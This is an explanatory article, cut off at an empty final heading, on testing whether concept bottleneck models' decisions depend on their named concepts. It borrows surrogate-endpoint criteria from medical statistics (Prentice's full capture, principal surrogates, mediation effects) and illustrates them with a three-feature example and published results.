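# Testing whether a model's decisions flow through its stated concepts

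## Concept bottleneck models and surrogate endpoints

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores a list of concepts people named in advance, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then computes its decision from those scores alone. Developers offer the scores as the explanation of the decision. A radiologist who doubts a model's grade for an arthritic knee can look up the score for each sign of the disease and adjust one to see whether the grade changes.

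Treating a concept bottleneck model's scores as the reasons for its decision assumes that the decision depends on the concepts the scores are named after, and not on other information in the scores. Medicine has decades of experience with a similar assumption. Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because strokes and deaths take years to count, and statisticians have developed criteria for when to trust a surrogate. It makes sense to apply the same criteria to a concept layer. No published work appears to do this in full, though, so the links between the two fields are analogies, even where the results in each field are well established.

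### Encoder, label predictor and scores

Researchers built models of this shape as early as 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but networks that went straight from image to answer soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with a simple method in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit's value differed from the one human annotators gave its concept.

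Here x is the input, c is the true concept values (the annotators' values, usually present or absent) and y is the true label. The first half of the model, the concept encoder g, turns the input into concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The second half, the label predictor f, turns the scores into a decision, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)), so the label predictor never receives x itself. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues define this class as models whose output depends on the input only through the predicted concepts.

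A concept's score can be a logit, a soft score or a hard score. The encoder outputs a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts the logit to a soft score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the concept is present. Rounding the soft score at 0.5 gives a hard score of 0 or 1, as in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). For example, logits of 2.2 and 0.4 become soft scores of 0.9 and 0.6, which both round to 1. A label predictor that takes soft scores or logits can use the difference between these two cases, but one that takes hard scores can't.

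### Three ways to train

Under independent training, the developer fits the encoder to the annotators' concept values and separately fits the label predictor to true concept values and true labels. The developer combines them only at test time, when the label predictor, trained on clean zeros and ones, has to use the encoder's imperfect scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch as the scheme's main drawback, along with a tendency toward lower accuracy.

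Sequential training removes the mismatch. The developer trains the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the label predictor on the scores the encoder produces.

Joint training fits both halves at once, by minimising a single combined loss:

Σᵢ [ L_task( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_concept( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Here i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. L_task measures how far the decision is from the true label, and L_concept measures how far each score is from the true concept value. The developer chooses the positive number λ, which sets how much the concept errors count. Joint training approaches ordinary training without the concepts as λ shrinks towards zero, and approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

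Joint training is the only scheme in which errors in predicting the label can change the encoder. If a slightly different score for "black wing" would help the label predictor, training will push the score that way unless the concept penalty would rise by more than the label loss would fall. Koh and colleagues describe this as refining the model's version of the concepts. Later authors are more critical, and call it leakage when a score holds information that the concept's true value does not contain.

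Terms vary a little. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard model" for independent training with hard scores, "soft model" for joint training with soft scores, and "logit model" for joint training with logits. The form of the score and the training scheme are separate choices, however, so other combinations are possible.

### Birds, knees and interventions

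Most experiments on these models use CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) gathered 11,788 images of 200 species from the photo site Flickr and paid crowd workers to mark 312 yes-or-no attributes on each image. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still reports its leakage measurements on CUB.

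The crowd workers were not birdwatchers, and their labels are noisy. For example, one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned the data by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. They then dropped attributes that occurred in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. Most later work on CUB uses some version of this processing. As a result, the "true" value of a concept for a photograph is the value typical of the species, even where the bird in the picture looks different.

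On this data, the independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues misclassified about 24% of the test birds, so the mismatch in independent training did no visible harm. The joint model misclassified 20%, and an ordinary network without concept training misclassified 17.5%. All three concept models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, so joint training raised species accuracy by about four points with almost no change in concept accuracy. The joint model's few concept errors may have mattered less for identifying species, or its concept scores may also have contained information besides the concepts. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

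Unlike earlier explanation methods, the 2020 models let a user act on the explanation. In an intervention, someone replaces a concept score by hand, usually with the true value, and recomputes the decision from the edited scores. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she sets that score to "absent" and the model produces a new grade. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds a second use, in which an expert supplies a known concept as a hint before the model processes the image.

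Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee x-ray records, with ten clinical signs as concepts and a four-level arthritis grade as the label. Correcting two of the ten signs cut the model's root mean square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In the second task, CUB, the label predictors of the sequential and joint models took logits, which can be any real number, so the experimenters could not simply substitute the true 0 or 1. They instead set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training values for an absent concept and to the 95th for a present one. They also corrected whole groups of concepts together, since a person who knows the wing is black also knows that it is not red. Accuracy on CUB also improved substantially, though a large gain required correcting several groups.

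### The surrogate endpoint in medicine

The FDA, the US agency that approves medicines, defines a surrogate endpoint as a measurement that a trial uses instead of directly measuring whether patients feel better, function better or live longer (*Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*). Between 2010 and 2012, it approved 45% of new drugs based on a surrogate endpoint.

Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, points out that lowering blood pressure does not immediately make patients feel or function better. The benefit is fewer heart attacks and strokes years later. Because many trials had already shown that benefit, the maker of a new blood-pressure drug only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

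*Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) later pooled the individual records of 344,716 people in 48 randomised trials. Lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 5 millimetres of mercury reduced the risk of a major cardiovascular event by about 10% over roughly four years. The risk of stroke fell by 13% and the risk of death from cardiovascular disease by 5%. Larger reductions in pressure brought proportionally larger reductions in risk. The drugs in these trials worked in different ways, and the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval or Licensure* marks blood pressure as "mechanism agnostic", meaning that it is acceptable for hypertension drugs however they work. Many other entries in the table apply only to a particular kind of drug.

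This evidence is persuasive because it compares treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the clinical outcome. It would not have been enough to show that people with high blood pressure have more strokes. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, in *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), asks for strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts an effect on the clinical outcome, usually from several randomised trials. It treats a correlation across patients as necessary but insufficient. As a cautionary case, the group cites CAST, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death, but raised mortality.

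### From drugs to images

A drug changes blood pressure, which changes the risk of stroke. Similarly, changing the input to a concept bottleneck model changes the concept scores, which change the decision. The change in input corresponds to the treatment, the concept scores to the surrogate endpoint, and the decision to the outcome.

The "treatment" can be any change to an image. Koh and colleagues cut the birds in CUB out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that a cuckoo that always appeared on a forest path in training appeared in a coffee shop at test time. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the relocated birds, and the concept bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. A new background should not change a bird's markings or species, but it evidently changed the bottleneck models' concept scores, since their concept error was about 7%, compared with 3%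 on the original photographs.

High concept accuracy shows that a model's concept scores agree with the true values across images, much as a surrogate endpoint may correlate with the clinical outcome across patients. The clinical standard for surrogates suggests a harder test, which is whether the change in the stated concepts accounts for the change in the decision when the input changes.

Testing a concept bottleneck model differs from testing a drug in two ways. Nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment on both the drug and the placebo, but anyone with access to a model can run it on both versions of an image and compare every score. A drug may also affect the heart by many routes besides blood pressure, whereas the label predictor in a plain concept bottleneck model receives only the concept scores. This design does not guarantee that decisions depend only on the stated concepts,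 because a score may carry more information than the concept's name and whether it is present, which is all the explanation gives its reader.

The word "outcome" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the model's own decision ŷ or the true label y. Koh and colleagues state that their interventions change a score inside the model and leave the world as it is. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a mistaken swelling score can improve the prediction, but relieving the patient's swelling would not improve the arthritis.

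One could study whether the named concepts suffice to determine a bird's species, y, from the annotations alone, without building a model. A test of whether a particular model's output, ŷ, depends on those concepts does not require correct predictions, so a model that misclassified every bird could still pass. Accuracy after an intervention involves both questions because it compares ŷ with y, and they need to be separated before a fall in accuracy counts as evidence about either.

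### An example with three features

A small artificial case lets us work out every test by hand. It has three independent features, a, b and u, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The true label is 1 when at least two of them are 1. Annotators have named a and b as concepts but not u, which matters just as much to the label. In a bird photograph, u might be a marking that the annotation scheme left out.

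The mutual information between two of these quantities, written I, is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Here H(X) is the entropy of X, meaning the average uncertainty about it, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ghahramani (2000), in *Information Theory*, imagines a dinner guest who has lost the apartment number in a building with four floors of eight apartments. Finding the right door among 32 takes five yes-or-no questions. A neighbour mentions that the host lives on the top floor, which leaves eight doors and three questions, so the neighbour has conveyed two bits.

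The same sum works for the label. Of the eight equally likely combinations of a, b and u, four give the label 1, so the entropy of the label is one full bit. Now suppose someone learns that a = 1. The label is then 1 unless b and u are both 0, so its probability rises to 3/4. The entropy of a 3/4 to 1/4 split is

¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂(4) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

By symmetry, the same uncertainty remains after learning that a = 0, so a alone has only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits of mutual information with the label.

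The model's score for b is exactly b. Its score for a is 0.9 when a and u are both 1, 0.6 when only a is 1, 0.4 when only u is 1, and 0.1 when both are 0, so it moves by 0.5 when a changes and by 0.3 when u changes. A simple label predictor can exploit this dependence on u by deciding 1 whenever the score for a plus half the score for b exceeds 0.75.

| a | b | u | True label | Score for a | Score for b | Decision |
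|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Rounded at 0.5, the scores for a and b equal a and b in every row, so concept accuracy is 100%. The decision also equals the true label in every row, so task accuracy is 100%. The numbers are invented, but trained models do behave like this. Parisini and colleagues trained a hard and a soft model on a toy task with two concepts and found essentially the same concept accuracy for both at the 0.5 threshold, although the soft model's score for each concept also depended on the label and on the other concept.

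In the two rows where a = 1 and b = 0, the rounded scores give the same explanation, "a present, b absent", but the model decides 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The architecture guarantees that the input reaches the decision only through the concept layer, but this doesn't settle whether the decision flowed through the stated concepts.

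## When a substitute captures the whole effect

A measurement can correlate closely with an outcome and still be a poor substitute for it in a trial. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore proposed a stricter definition of a surrogate. Most trials test the null hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference. Under Prentice's definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of this hypothesis for the measurement is also a valid test of it for the true outcome.

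Under this definition, a measurement is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Prentice suggested that smoking records could replace lung cancer as the endpoint in a trial of anti-smoking education. They would be no use in a trial of a drug to prevent lung cancer, because the drug could work without changing how much anyone smokes.

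### Prentice's criteria

Let Z stand for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Prentice's main criterion, full capture, is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment they received does not change the probability of any outcome. Prentice stated the condition in terms of the rate of deaths or other events at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to then, but the reasoning is the same for a single measurement.

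To see why full capture is useful, we can split the outcome probabilities by surrogate value:

P(T | Z) = Σₛ P(T | S = s, Z) · P(S = s | Z)

Under full capture, we can drop Z from the first factor. If the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, we can also drop Z from the second factor, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome either. Therefore, a treatment that affects the outcome must also affect the surrogate.

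Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, P(T | S) ≠ P(T). Without this requirement, a coin toss would qualify as a surrogate whenever the treatment had no effect on the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list these two criteria and two others, that the treatment affects the surrogate and that it affects the outcome.

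The whole effect is hard to capture. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. For the diagnosis to capture the whole effect of screening, screening must make no difference to the death rate among women with the diagnosis or among women without it. The definition of "advanced" therefore has to cover nearly every dangerous tumour but exclude tumours that are less deadly when screening finds them, which gets harder as the definition gets broader.

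Full capture is also hard to confirm, because it requires that there be no difference, and a small trial can easily miss one. Buyse and Molenberghs give an example from a trial of the drug interferon-α against macular degeneration, an eye disease. The outcome was losing three or more lines on a vision chart after a year, and the proposed surrogate was losing two or more lines after six months. Among patients with the early loss, 79% on placebo and 81% on interferon went on to the later loss. Among patients without the early loss, the figures were 14% and 23%. Buyse and Molenberghs count full capture as satisfied here, but the gap between 14% and 23% is based on only nine patients in each group. We can't tell from these data whether the gap is due to chance or to a real effect that the surrogate missed.

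Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his criteria. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, now describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice.

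### Three conditions for a model

To apply full capture to a concept bottleneck model, we have to choose the surrogate and the outcome. The treatment is the input x. The surrogate can be the concept scores ĉ or the true concept values c, and the outcome can be the decision ŷ or the true label y. Three of the combinations are important and easy to confuse. In the table, "A ⊥ B given C" means that once we know C, learning B does not help predict A. The conditions have no standard names, so the names in the table are only labels.

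| | Condition | Formula | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score capture | ŷ ⊥ x given ĉ | The architecture |
| 2 | Concept capture | ŷ ⊥ x given c | Whether the named concepts account for the model's decisions |
| 3 | Label capture | y ⊥ x given c | The choice of concepts |

A strict bottleneck satisfies score capture because its label predictor receives only the scores. Koh and colleagues chose the name "concept bottleneck model" for this reason. Some later designs are not strict. Espinosa Zarlenga describes models that compute the decision as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted representation of the input, so the decision can depend on the input in ways the scores do not reflect.

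It's worth checking whether a model's decisions depend on its concept scores before running any test on those scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures on two measures of leakage. An energy-based model had leakage of 0.0017 on one measure and zero on the other, while a plain concept bottleneck model had 0.0523 and 0.0124. The energy-based model's leakage was so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

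An explanation needs concept capture. For a plain concept bottleneck model, which always gives the same decision for the same image, this means that any two images with the same true concept values must get the same decision. This can fail because the encoder makes a mistake, such as scoring a dark brown wing as black. The explanation is then wrong about the bird, but it may be right about why the model made its decision, and a user can spot the error by looking at the photograph. Concept capture can also fail because a score contains extra information, even when every concept in the explanation is correct. To separate the two cases, one can compare images that share both their true concept values and their rounded scores. If the decisions differ, mistaken concepts are not the reason.

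Label capture holds if the annotators' concepts include everything in the image that helps predict the label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that concept bottleneck models implicitly rely on this assumption, which is often false in real problems.

### The conditions in the three-feature example

In the earlier example, the true label is 1 when at least two of a, b and u are 1, and only a and b are named concepts. The model's eight inputs produce eight different pairs of scores. The scores therefore determine the decision, so score capture holds. But they also determine the whole input, including u, so the bottleneck has not removed any information about the input.

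Concept capture fails. When a and b are equal, they determine the decision, but when they differ, the decision equals u. Someone who knows only a and b is certain of the decision half the time and has to guess the other half, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits. Label capture fails by the same 0.5 bits, because the model's decisions always match the true labels.

Either concept capture or label capture can also hold without the other. Suppose we replace the label predictor with one that decides 1 only if both scores round to 1. The decision now depends on a and b alone, so concept capture holds. Label capture still fails because the labels have not changed, and accuracy drops to 75%. Now suppose we restore the original model but change the task so that the true label is 1 only when a and b are both 1. Label capture holds, but concept capture fails because the model still uses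 u. Accuracy is again 75%.

On the original task, 75% is the best accuracy any model can reach from a and b alone. A more accurate model must be using something else, so its accuracy alone shows that concept capture fails. This is also why a poor choice of concepts encourages leakage. If the label depends on more than the concepts, training for accuracy rewards scores that contain the missing information.

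Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective does nothing to prevent this. It requires each score to predict its concept, and a score that encoded the entire image could still do that. They propose a further requirement,

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0,

where Zⱼ is the score for concept j, X is the input and Cⱼ is the true concept value. If we already know whether the concept is present, the score must then contain no further information about the image. The example's score for a misses this target by a full bit, because for either value of a, the score reveals u.

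To enforce the requirement, Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. They also add random noise to the scores. If the penalty worked perfectly and the noise in each score were independent of the rest, the scores would depend on the image only through the true concept values, and concept capture would follow. In practice, training trades off the penalty against the label loss, so the trained model still needs to be tested.

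### Inference in one direction

When a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect on the outcome, the treatment can't change the outcome without also changing the surrogate. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (Berger, 2004) showed that, "contrary to popular belief", the treatment can still change the surrogate without changing the outcome.

Buyse and Molenberghs had already constructed an example with 500 invented patients in each group. The surrogate takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the probability of the outcome is 20%, 50% and 80% respectively, whatever the treatment. Full capture therefore holds. The treatment changes the surrogate considerably:

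| | Surrogate 0 | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 60% | 30% | 56% |
| Treatment | 30% | 20% | 50% | 56% |

The treatment moves some patients to the low-risk value and others to the high-risk value, and the two changes cancel exactly. Buyse and Molenberghs proved that this can't happen with a surrogate that has only two values and predicts the outcome. Prentice excluded treatments whose effects cancel exactly, and wrote that the exclusion would usually be harmless but needed a justification. So Berger's criticism applies more to full capture on its own than to Prentice's whole proposal.

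This gap is serious in medicine, because a regulator who sees an effect on the surrogate wants to infer an effect on an outcome that may be years away. It matters less for a model, which produces its concepts and decision at once, so nobody needs to infer the decision from the concepts. Concept capture does guarantee that if two images get different decisions, at least one named concept differs between them, which is what someone relying on the explanation wants to know.

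The missing direction still limits what a list of concepts can explain. In the earlier model, which decides 1 only when a and b are both present, changing an image from "a present, b absent" to "a absent, b present" changes both concepts but leaves the decision at 0. Similarly, a bird model might display 112 correct scores but use only five of them. Even a model that gives every image the same decision satisfies concept capture, so Prentice's requirement that the surrogate predict the outcome is needed here too. A user cannot learn from either requirement which of the displayed concepts affected a particular decision.

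### Comparing different people

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin raised a more basic objection, which Gilbert and Hudgens explain and develop in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*. The test for full capture compares treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. But the treatment has already affected that value in the treated patients, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

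Suppose a drug lowers everyone's systolic blood pressure by 15 points. A patient who measures 130 on the drug would have measured 145 without it, while a patient who measures 130 on placebo has a natural pressure of 130. The treated patient may have more artery damage from years of high pressure. If treated patients at 130 have more strokes than untreated patients at 130, the earlier damage could be the cause rather than the drug. Randomisation makes the two groups alike as a whole, but not the subgroups that share a blood pressure after treatment.

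Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping patients by both the surrogate value they would have without the treatment, S(0), and the value they would have with it, S(1). The treatment can't change which group a patient belongs to, so the groups work like age or sex at the start of the trial, and comparisons within them are fair. They called a measurement a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on the outcome among patients with S(0) = S(1). This condition expresses causal necessity, which means that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. They called a measurement that merely satisfies full capture a statistical surrogate. Gilbert and Hudgens added causal sufficiency, which requires that a large enough effect on the surrogate always come with an effect on the outcome.

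Nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1) in the same patient, so researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions. In HIV vaccine trials, almost nobody on placebo develops an immune response to HIV, so S(0) is practically the same for everyone. Gilbert and Hudgens predict the placebo group's missing S(1) from a measurement taken before vaccination. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials*, instead combine several trials, assuming that the treatment has the same effect within each group of patients in every trial. They need at least three trials if the treatment might worsen the surrogate for some patients. Using data from ten colon cancer trials, they concluded that three-year survival without a recurrence satisfied both causal necessity and causal sufficiency as a surrogate for five-year survival.

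Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objects that a principal surrogate may still be useless for prediction. The definition concerns a study in which researchers measure both the surrogate and the outcome, but surrogates are meant to predict the outcome in later studies, under new conditions, where researchers measure only the surrogate. He also criticises Frangakis and Rubin for refusing to ask what would happen if someone set the surrogate directly. Their reason is that trials do not control the surrogate, which hardly applies to a neural network, where anyone with access can overwrite a score.

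A strong surrogate carries the treatment's entire causal effect on the outcome. The statistician Steffen Lauritzen proposed this criterion in 2004, and Jiang and colleagues note that it is more demanding than principal surrogacy. In a strict bottleneck, the concept scores are a strong surrogate for the decision by design, since there is no other path. The true concept values may not be a strong surrogate, however. In the three-feature example, u affects the decision through the score for a without changing either a or b.

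### Running the same image twice

The objection about different people mostly doesn't apply to a model, because we can run the model on the same image before and after an edit. If annotators also label the concepts in both versions, we know whether the edit changed any of them. We can then test causal necessity directly on the pairs where no concept changed.

The three-feature example has four pairs of inputs that differ only in u. In the two pairs where a and b differ, the decision changes with u, so causal necessity fails.

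It's better to look at individual pairs than at averages. Suppose a model has a fourth feature, v, also equally likely to be 0 or 1, and decides 1 whenever u and v differ. Changing u from 0 to 1 then raises the decision when v is 0 and lowers it when v is 1. The average effect of u is zero, even though changing u reverses the decision for every image. Similarly, *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that Prentice's condition describes a population, so it can hold even when a treatment has perverse effects on individual patients.

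A test with edited images covers only the edits that someone thought to make, much as Prentice's surrogates are valid only for particular treatments. In the three-feature example, two testers could vary a and b but never touch u. If u is 0 in all of the first tester's images and 1 in all of the second's, the first will see the model decide 1 only when both concepts are present, while the second will see it decide 1 when either is present. Each tester will find that the concepts fully account for the decisions, but they will disagree about the rule, and neither will discover u.

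Suitable edits are also hard to make with real photographs, because they have to change the image without changing any named concept. Koh and colleagues' images of birds moved onto new backgrounds come close. Testing for concept capture with them would mean counting how often the same bird gets a different decision on a different background, which an overall error rate does not measure. Running the model twice does not help with label capture, because the true label does not come from the model.

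A single pair of images with the same concepts but different decisions refutes concept capture, so most trained networks will probably fail the test. Strong surrogates in medicine have the same problem. In *Discussion of ‘Causation and Graphical Models’*, Vansteelandt argues that almost every disease has some pathway to the outcome that bypasses the surrogate, but that a surrogate can still be extremely valuable. He would rather measure how good a surrogate is than decide whether it qualifies as one.

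## Direct effects, indirect effects and the proportion explained

One way to grade a surrogate, rather than simply accept or reject it, is to measure how much of the treatment's effect passes through it. Mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with this question, splits an effect into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct part, which bypasses it.

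Direct and indirect effects can work against each other. Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, give the standard example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots, so it may raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly.

### Four effects

As before, S(1) and S(0) are the mediator's values with and without the treatment. T(z, s) is the outcome if someone sets the treatment to z, which is 1 or 0, and the mediator to s. Pearl's four effects, with E for the average over patients, are:

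| Effect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total | E[T(1, S(1)) − T(0, S(0))] |
| Controlled direct, at s | E[T(1, s) − T(0, s)] |
| Natural direct | E[T(1, S(0)) − T(0, S(0))] |
| Natural indirect | E[T(0, S(1)) − T(0, S(0))] |

Some invented numbers for the pill show how these differ. Suppose 1 woman in 1,000 gets a clot if she is neither pregnant nor on the pill. The pill adds 2 cases per 1,000 and pregnancy adds 8. A quarter of the women become pregnant without the pill, and none do with it. The risk is then 3 per 1,000 either way (1 + 8/4 without the pill and 1 + 2 with it), so the pill's total effect is zero.

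The controlled direct effect compares women on and off the pill while holding pregnancy fixed, and is +2 whether or not they are pregnant. The natural direct effect is the change in risk if everyone took the pill but pregnancies stayed as they would have been without it. The risk would rise from 3 to 5, which is also an effect of +2. The natural indirect effect is the change in risk if no one took the pill but the pregnancies were prevented anyway. The risk would fall from 3 to 1, an effect of −2.

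Some papers define the natural indirect effect with the treatment switched on, as E[T(1, S(1)) − T(1, S(0))]. *Methods of analysis for survival outcomes with time-updated mediators* (Tanner, Sharples and colleagues, 2022) uses this version. It and the natural direct effect always sum to the total effect, whereas Pearl's version is only guaranteed to do so when the treatment and the mediator don't interact. The two versions are equal for the pill because the pill adds the same risk to every woman, but they can be completely different for a neural network.

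### Assumptions in a trial and in a network

Nobody can observe T(1, S(0)), the outcome for a patient who takes the treatment but keeps the mediator value they would have had without it, so researchers have to infer it from other patients. Tanner and colleagues list the assumptions this requires. No unmeasured factor may influence any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. The treatment also must not affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome.

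Randomising the treatment only removes confounding by factors that influence the treatment. Suppose a blood-pressure drug also reduces inflammation, and inflammation affects both blood pressure and strokes. The last assumption then fails, and measuring inflammation would not be enough to identify the natural effects.

These problems do not arise when the mediator is a network's concept scores. To obtain T(1, S(0)), we run the model on the edited image but overwrite the scores with those from the original. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the input reaches the output only through the concept layer, the assumption about the mediator and the outcome holds by construction. Language model researchers use a similar technique, activation patching, which replaces an internal value during one run with its value from another.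 *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes this as measuring natural indirect effects.

A strict concept bottleneck model computes its decision only from the concept scores. The direct effect is therefore zero for every pair of images, and 100% of any effect passes through the scores, whatever information they contain. The measurement is informative only for models with an extra path that bypasses the scores.

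To measure how much of an effect passes through the true concept values, we have to change the image. Setting a bird's true wing colour, for example, means producing a photograph in which only the wing colour differs. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that one concept can be changed alone, and point out that this assumption can fail when concepts exclude each other. A plain grey belly, for instance, can't become red and stay grey.

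### Changing one concept and nothing else

Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect as the average change in a classifier's output when someone adds a concept to an image and leaves everything else alone:

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, and "do" means that someone sets the concept rather than finding images that already have it. To show why this distinction matters, they drew images of a single bar and trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its answer. But TCAV, a popular method that scores concepts from a network's internal representations, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

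When the colours matched the classes 99% of the time, the network did use colour, with a causal effect of 0.58. Comparing its average outputs for red and green bars gave an estimate of 1.00. Correlational scores can therefore exaggerate a concept's influence even when the network does use that concept.

Changing one concept in a photograph is harder than recolouring a drawn bar. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They tested it on scenes into which they had pasted objects, so they knew the true effects. Where the true effect was 0.69, comparing two generated images gave an estimate of 0.65, while comparing a real image with a generated counterpart gave only 0.35. The network can also pick up the correlations it is meant to remove, for instance by drawing cars whenever someone asks for bicycles. For natural photographs,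 there is usually no known effect to check the estimates against.

When the input is text, people can make the edits themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service, had been different. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers rated each edited review to check whether the intended aspect had changed. The researchers then compared how a model's output actually changed with the changes that various explanation methods predicted. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired ratings and uses the model's output for that review.

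A person's rewrite is only a guess at what the reviewer would have written. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generated texts from causal models they had written. In their set of job applications, gender affects the applicant's quality only through other attributes, such as education and work experience. When they changed an applicant's gender, they recalculated those attributes with the same random draws, and a language model rewrote the personal statement from the same template. The best explanation method had an average error of 0.34, where zero is perfect, and ordered the effects of different changes correctly 74% of the time.

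The ranking of methods also changed. In earlier work on CEBaB, asking a language model to write the edited text had worked better than looking up a similar example. On the new data, the language model's edits did much worse, with an error of 0.55. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating human edits, and methods that do this score well on that dataset.

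The two benchmarks also measure somewhat different effects. A CEBaB edit is meant to hold the other aspects fixed, so it gives a direct effect. Changing an applicant's gender in the newer data also changes whatever depends on gender, so it gives a total effect. Anyone who explains a decision by gender should specify which effect they mean. The same question can arise with a concept bottleneck model, because its concepts may influence each other. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that arrange the concepts in a causal graph, and reports label accuracy comparable to that of models without one.

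A concept's effect on a model can also differ from its effect in the world. In the job applications, the true effect of gender on the applicant's quality was 0.369 on Toker and colleagues' scale. A small language model they trained on the data had a sensitivity to gender of 0.361, while GPT-4o, which they did not train on the data, had 0.208. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o's decisions should give 0.208, even though that understates gender's true effect on quality.

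### Confounded annotations

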